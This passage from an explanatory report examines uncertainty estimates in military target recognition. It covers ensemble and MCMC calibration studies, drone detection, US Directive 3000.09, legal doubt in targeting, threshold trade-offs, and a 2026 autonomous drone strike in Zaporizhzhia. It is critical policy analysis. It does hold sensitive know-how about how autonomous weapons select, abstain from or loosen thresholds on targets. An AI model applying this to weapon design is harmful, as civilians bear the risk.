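| Sub-Arctic summer | 66 | 99 | 90 |
| Tropical | 51 | 97 | 91 |

The MCMC network became much less confident when the atmosphere changed, while the ensembles' confidence hardly changed. Sahay, Ries and colleagues judged the dense ensemble overconfident and preferred the convolutional one. However, at a fixed false alarm rate, the convolutional ensemble's detection rates were about the same as the MCMC network's. These rates are averages over all nine scenes, so they do not show whether the MCMC network's lower confidence in the tropical scenes was justified.

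The way they calculated confidence probably exaggerated it. Their 80 per cent interval is

$$\bar p \pm 1.28\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability, $s$ the standard deviation between members and $M$ the number of members. This formula describes how precisely ten networks estimate the average of all the networks that training could produce. It does not describe how far the networks differ. If the average is 85 per cent and the standard deviation is 10 points, the formula gives about 81 to 89 per cent, so the pixel counts as high-confidence. Without the division by $\sqrt{10}$, the interval is 72 to 98 per cent and the pixel does not count. Adding members narrows the interval even when they disagree as much as before.

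Another Sandia comparison, *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* by Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023), included dropout and a bootstrap ensemble, which resamples the training data for each network. On the same noon scene, its deep ensemble of small dense networks placed 71 per cent of pixels in the high-confidence set, compared with 99 per cent in the earlier test. The two tests used different formulas, which may explain much of the gap, but the training also differed.

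A larger high-confidence set can reflect better knowledge or overconfidence. To find out which, Ries and colleagues generated artificial two-class data for which they knew the true class probability at every point. A 90 per cent interval should contain that probability 90 per cent of the time. In the table, the first column of figures comes from the hyperspectral scene and the other two from the artificial data.

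| Method | High-confidence pixels (%) | Intervals containing the truth (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | 81 | 91 | 4 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 78 | 84 | 4 |
| Dropout | 74 | 67 | 4 |
| Deep ensemble | 71 | 48 | 4 |
| Variational inference | 27 | 59 | 8 |

The deep ensemble had as low a calibration error as any other method, but fewer than half of its intervals contained the true value, probably because its members all trained on the same data. The bootstrap also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of data, and it requires no more computation.

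Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, but they used larger networks and measured the quality of the averaged prediction rather than the width of an interval. A developer with few training images might have to choose between better predictions and a spread that more accurately reflects the uncertainty. Intervals that are too narrow matter most when a system compares them with a fixed limit, as under the high-confidence rule, but they could still rank images correctly from least to most doubtful.

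The painted discs are a simplified task because the target material was the same in every scene. In *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning for hyperspectral target detection and identification*, Klein, Carr and colleagues (2022) assessed dropout, ensembles and variational networks on noisy and unfamiliar hyperspectral data. They also compared an ensemble with a linear method on aerial infrared images of real targets. They point out that a neural network tends to choose one material with high confidence even when several could match the spectrum, whereas linear methods usually do not.

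### Drones and birds

Systems that watch for drones near airports or military sites often mistake birds for drones. *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Unmanned Aircraft System Detection using Deep Ensembles* (Sahay, Birch and colleagues, 2022) tested an ensemble of object detectors on images from deployed cameras. The ensemble made significantly fewer errors than single detectors and raised few false alarms on wildlife.

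*An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022) also used camera images collected in the field. Its ensemble had low uncertainty on ordinary test images and high uncertainty on deliberately altered ones. The altered images still showed the same objects, so the experiment does not test whether uncertainty would also be high for a new type of drone.

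Researchers at Sandia now use ensembles to decide which training images to create. They look for images with high uncertainty, generate similar synthetic ones, retrain the networks and measure the uncertainty again (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*). They can vary the drone, the terrain, the weather and the presence of birds. Early results show that the network is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high. The researchers have not yet determined which features of an image cause the uncertainty, or how high it should be before the system raises an alert or withholds a decision.

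*Deep Learning Model Uncertainty Estimation Using Monte Carlo Dropout* (Hooker, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, studies a network that estimates a drone's orientation, which is useful for laser weapons. The test images showed miniature drones, and some were unlike the training data. The predictions varied more between dropout passes when the error was larger, and Hooker proposed a limit on the variance above which users should not trust the network. This correlation could come from pooling familiar and unfamiliar images, if the unfamiliar ones had both larger errors and more variance. Variance might then still predict errors poorly within each group. *Application of AI for Automatic Aimpoint Selection for HEL* (Agrawal, 2025) describes further work at the school that used dropout to judge the reliability of predictions for high-energy lasers.

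### Few comparisons and no flight computers

The evidence is too scattered to rank the methods for target recognition. Sandia's study and the one by Klein and colleagues each compared dropout and ensembles on the same data, but most of the other studies tested a single method, either against an ordinary network or with no comparison. These comparisons don't include Laplace approximations or single-pass ensembles, so the case for using them on military images still depends on results from other kinds of data.

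Experimenters also chose most of the changes they tested, and some used their knowledge of those changes to design the system. The wake detector's rule depends on how rotation affects the sea, and the radar alarm's threshold depends on examples of the manipulation. The designers of a drone sent to a new theatre would not have this knowledge in advance. The change of satellite and the move from simulated to measured vehicles are more realistic tests, and in both the networks' predictions themselves became much less accurate.

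The hardware results are of little use for planning an onboard system. The 21 minutes and 4 seconds at Sandia are training times on a server processor. Costa and colleagues and Lekhak and colleagues trained on workstation graphics cards. The vehicle, ship, landmine and Sandia ensemble studies do not report how much time or energy a prediction takes on the kind of computer found in drones.

Running time can be roughly estimated for two of the systems. The vehicle ensemble needs 25 passes for each object, which would take about 30 ms per vehicle at the 1.2 ms per pass that a Jetson Orin Nano took to run MobileNetV2. ResNet-18 would probably take longer because it requires considerably more arithmetic. Flynn and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the first few networks, so a smaller ensemble might be enough.

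Sandia's MCMC network is tiny, but its training run produced at least 4,000 settings of the weights. Using all of them would take nearly 2 million multiplications per pixel, or about 3 trillion for a test scene of 1.5 million pixels. An ensemble of ten networks of the same size would need about 7 billion for the same scene. MCMC gave the best uncertainty estimates in Sandia's comparison, but it would need about 400 times as much arithmetic as the ensemble unless a small selection of the sampled networks worked nearly as well.

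## What can a weapon do with a high uncertainty score?

A high uncertainty score affects what a weapon does only if someone has decided how the weapon should respond to it. The weapon can refer the decision to a person, wait for more information, abandon the attack or, if its designers allow it, attack anyway.

### Ask, hold or abort

A weapon can refer a decision to an operator only if it has a working radio link, someone is free to answer and there is enough time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The Altius can find and track possible targets by itself, but an operator decides whether to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If an operator takes ten seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200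 metres, and a missile at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres. Waiting for an answer is therefore more practical for a drone that can circle than for a missile about to reach its target.

Holding means delaying the decision to get a closer view, another angle or a reading from a different sensor. This helps more with a blurred or partly hidden object than with one of an unknown class. In principle, a weapon could hold when aleatoric uncertainty is high and ask or abort when epistemic uncertainty is high, but estimates of the two are often too unreliable for this.

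A weapon that aborts does not attack the object. It might instead look for another target, fly home or come down in a place chosen before launch. Aborting also carries risks, because an armed drone that aborts over a city still has to come down somewhere.

Without a radio link, the weapon cannot get a decision from an operator. It can hold off until its fuel or battery runs low, but then it must abort or attack without one. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after losing the link, but an operator had already selected that target. A weapon that selects its own target out of radio contact depends entirely on choices people made before launch.

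### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. It allows them, but requires senior officials to approve most types before development and again before use. Its January 2023 text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls for enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

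The 2012 version from the U.S. Department of Defense used "seek" where the 2023 version uses "obtain". A weapon could "seek" input by sending a question over a jammed channel, but to "obtain" input it must receive an answer. Read literally, the 2023 wording requires a weapon with no link to end an attack it can't complete within its limits. The 2023 version also drops "human" before "operator", but it still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

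The clause does not mention uncertainty or require anyone to limit it. A commander could set a maximum uncertainty score as one of the "other" limits, and a score above it would then trigger the clause. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the limit on area was new in 2023. The same revision weakened the testing requirement. Tests previously had to "ensure" that a weapon would behave as intended, but now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

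This wording may change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could cut testing short or limit human judgement over the use of force. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls on Congress to put safeguards into the defence authorisation act for 2027, which would make them harder for the Pentagon to revise.

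### Legal doubt and numerical doubt

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. A similar presumption protects objects that normally have a civilian use, such as homes and schools. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but in 2023 it revised its military manual to require a similar presumption.

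An uncertainty score estimates the uncertainty in a network's classification of an image, whereas this legal doubt is about whether a person or object is a lawful target. That can depend on facts no class label contains. A recogniser may correctly identify a soldier with 99 per cent confidence, but attacking that soldier is unlawful if he is surrendering. It may correctly identify a lorry without indicating whether the lorry carries shells or furniture.

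Even when the classes separate military from civilian objects, predictive entropy can rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose a network gives a vehicle a 60 per cent probability of being one model of enemy tank and 40 per cent of being another. The entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two classes, but the object is a tank either way. For another vehicle, the network gives 95 per cent to tank and 5 per cent to school bus. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, although an attacker should worry more about this case. A system could add up the probabilities of all the civilian classes instead, but that sum would still leave out every kind of civilian object that has no class of its own.

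The probabilities also depend on the mix of objects in the training data. Suppose a recogniser trained on equal numbers of military and civilian lorries gives a lorry a 90 per cent probability of being military. The odds are 9 to 1, and because the training data were evenly split, they come entirely from the image. In a town where one lorry in a hundred is military, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives

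$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{99}=\frac{1}{11}$$

The lorry then has a 1 in 12 chance of being military. An officer who knows the town could take this into account, but a threshold fitted on the training data would not reflect it.

The law does not set a percentage at which doubt begins. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the available information. The commander can consider intelligence reports, the time of day and what people nearby are doing, while the score is usually computed from one image or a short series of images. A high score can therefore be a good reason for legal doubt, but a low score is not enough to rule it out.

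### An illustrative case

Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are unfamiliar. A detector based on the recogniser's uncertainty flags 80 per cent of the unfamiliar objects and 20 per cent of the familiar ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Familiar | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The detector correctly flags 40 unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 190 familiar ones, so about one flag in six is correct. It misses 10 unfamiliar objects. If the weapon attacks only unflagged objects, the share of unfamiliar objects among its possible targets falls from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. However, the 770 unflagged objects may also include familiar ones that the recogniser has put in the wrong class.

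If the weapon refers all 230 flags to an operator who needs 30 seconds for each, the review takes almost two hours. Without a link to the operator, the weapon has to pass over all 230 flagged objects, including 190 of the 950 familiar ones.

The result also depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. Suppose the weapon moves to a region where 300 of 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, and the detector still flags the same percentages of familiar and unfamiliar objects. It misses 60 unfamiliar objects and accepts 560 familiar ones, so almost 10 per cent of the unflagged objects are unfamiliar. The risk from relying on the detector is more than seven times as high as before, although its error rates have not changed.

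### Repeated looks and independent checks

A camera may photograph the same object hundreds of times, which seems to give the system hundreds of chances to notice that the object is unfamiliar. If the system had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing an unfamiliar object in each photograph, it would still have missed 4 per cent of unfamiliar objects after two photographs and 0.8 per cent after three. On average, that is fewer than one of the 50 unfamiliar objects after three photographs.

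But repeated looks by the same recogniser are not independent. An unlisted vehicle shaped like a tank has the same shape in the next frame, and the network processes it with the same weights. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed objects resemble a known class from every angle, and the detector misses the other 2 because of a passing shadow or a bad view. More looks will probably catch those 2, but the detector will still miss the 8 however often the camera photographs them. Ensembles have a similar weakness, because their members can make the same mistake.

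Repeated looks can also produce more false flags. If the weapon abstains whenever any look raises a flag, and false flags occur independently, it flags 464 familiar objects after three looks, compared with 190 after one. Averaging the scores over many frames avoids much of this increase.

An independent check is one that fails for different reasons. It might use a heat sensor, a report from people on the ground or an operator with access to other information. If a second check also catches 80 per cent of unfamiliar objects and its failures are unrelated to the first one's, the two together miss 2 of the 50. If each has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, they also flag 342 familiar objects, so adding the second check increases the number of missed targets. A different device does not guarantee independence. Fog can degrade two cameras at once, and an operator who sees only the drone's own picture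 and label may repeat its mistake.

### Why users may loosen the threshold

A unit using the weapon in the example would see it reject one familiar object in five, including some enemy vehicles that went on to attack. The benefit is harder to see, because nobody may ever learn that a rejected object was a school bus. Commanders under pressure therefore have a reason to raise the uncertainty threshold so that the weapon abstains less often.

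The table shows what this might do to the 1,000 objects.

| Setting | Unfamiliar objects flagged | Unfamiliar objects missed | Familiar objects flagged | Unfamiliar share of unflagged objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 190 | 1.3 |
| Looser | 30 | 20 | 95 | 2.3 |
| Very loose | 20 | 30 | 38 | 3.2 |
| No detector | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0 |

The looser setting halves the false flags and doubles the misses. The numbers in this example are invented, but a detector with these settings would have an AUROC of about 0.83, close to the 0.84 that a deep ensemble achieved for unknown objects in a published test on computer-generated driving scenes.

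Enemy forces who know that the weapon passes over objects it does not recognise can also try to make it abstain by changing the outlines of their vehicles. Crews in Ukraine already weld metal cages onto tanks to protect them against drones. Each change that works puts more pressure on the attacker to loosen the threshold or retrain the recogniser on the new shapes.

Directive 3000.09 is a partial check on this. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive also requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing. But it does not specify whether a looser abstention threshold counts as such a change, even though tests at the original setting show little about how many mistakes the weapon will make at the new one.

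### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. *The New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* repeats the investigation's quote from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who considers these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

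DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), summarising the *Times* account, reports that operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and its software picked the exact target when the drone got close, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. On the way, the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

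The wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Jetson Orin computers but no radio antennas. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain pictures and the code that listed the objects to attack. These files are much stronger evidence of what the software did than a chip alone. The evidence still comes from one side in the war, and the published accounts do not mention whether the code estimated uncertainty.

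Better uncertainty estimates would not have corrected the choice of target. Propane tanks at a petrol station normally serve civilians, and attackers may lawfully strike such a place only if its use or purpose makes it a military objective. The developers had apparently trained the drone to look for such tanks, so its uncertainty should have been low when it recognised one correctly. A more reliable recogniser would have made an attack more likely to succeed. Local officials told the *Times* that they did not know why Russia had picked these targets for its tests.

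The score would not have prevented the crash either. It measures uncertainty about what an object is, and the drone hit the wall because it failed to steer around a building. A separate system that monitored navigation might have detected the problem, but the drone would still have been carrying explosives over a residential area. Without an antenna, it also could not request help from an operator.

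An uncertainty score might have mattered if the drone had mistaken something else for a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the *Times* that its developers had trained it in simulation, and real streets differ from simulated ones. But in the US Air Force test on radar images, an ensemble trained only on simulated images did worse than a single network, so an uncertainty score is not a dependable safeguard here either.

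The description "fully autonomous" is also debatable. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One could argue that the operators selected the tanks as a group when they chose the petrol station. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has never made clear how narrow such a group must be. Whichever label applies, no one could review the drone's final choice.

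### A boundary drawn by people

Limiting where a weapon may attack takes much less computing power than running an ensemble. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, September 2026) describes a Swedish start-up's attack drones, which run a small AI model on a Jetson Orin Nano and choose and bomb targets without human input or outside communications. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

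If such a map marks the only area where attacks are allowed, the software can check a target's position with simple geometry. It draws a line from the position to a point far outside the area and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the position is inside. For a boundary with 20 sides, this takes perhaps a few hundred arithmetic operations, while one forward pass through even a compact image classifier takes hundreds of millions.

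A boundary excludes everything outside it, whatever the recogniser outputs. If the permitted area contains 100 of the 1,000 objects in the example, with the same share of unfamiliar ones, the detector misses 1 unfamiliar object instead of 10 and raises 19 false flags instead of 190. A commander can also understand a boundary by looking at a map, but a threshold of, say, 0.4 bits of mutual information is much harder to understand.

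The boundary works only if the drone knows where it and the target are. If the drone navigates by comparing camera pictures with stored terrain, snow may cause it to get lost and also confuse its recogniser, so both safeguards could fail together. People can also enter the area after someone has drawn the map, so the boundary works best in a small area for a short time.

A boundary would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia if the people who chose the petrol station had also drawn the boundary, because they would have put the station inside it. Restricting attacks to an area also does not prevent a drone from crashing outside it.

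### Human control or false assurance?

*Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (El País, 2026), the *Times* article in Spanish, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer. An uncertainty score can support either argument, depending on what happens after the weapon reports high uncertainty.

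The argument for using the score is that human attention is limited. An operator who has to check 1,000 identifications may approve them by habit. If the detector refers only 230 of them, the operator can spend more time on each and will see 40 of the 50 unfamiliar objects, which they may identify better than the detector. The score can also be used to stop an attack when no operator is available, unlike in a weapon that always attacks its recogniser's top choice. A commander who sets the threshold before launch exercises some judgement over the attack even if the link later fails. A record of the scores could also help investigators establish whether a weapon attacked despite high uncertainty.

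The opposing argument is that people may take the absence of a flag as a sign that an attack is safe. In the example, 770 objects pass without a flag, and an operator might assume that they have been checked. The detector has tested only whether they look unfamiliar to the network, not whether they are lawful targets, and it has missed one unfamiliar object in five. Operators who find that most flags are false may also start to dismiss them. A commander might use the score to justify removing the operator, on the grounds that the weapon can identify uncertain cases itself.

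The argument for an uncertainty score is stronger when an operator has a working link, enough time and information from outside the weapon, because a high score can then lead to a better decision. On a drone without an antenna, a high score can at most make the weapon hold or abort. This automatic filter may save lives, but human control over the attack still ends at launch.
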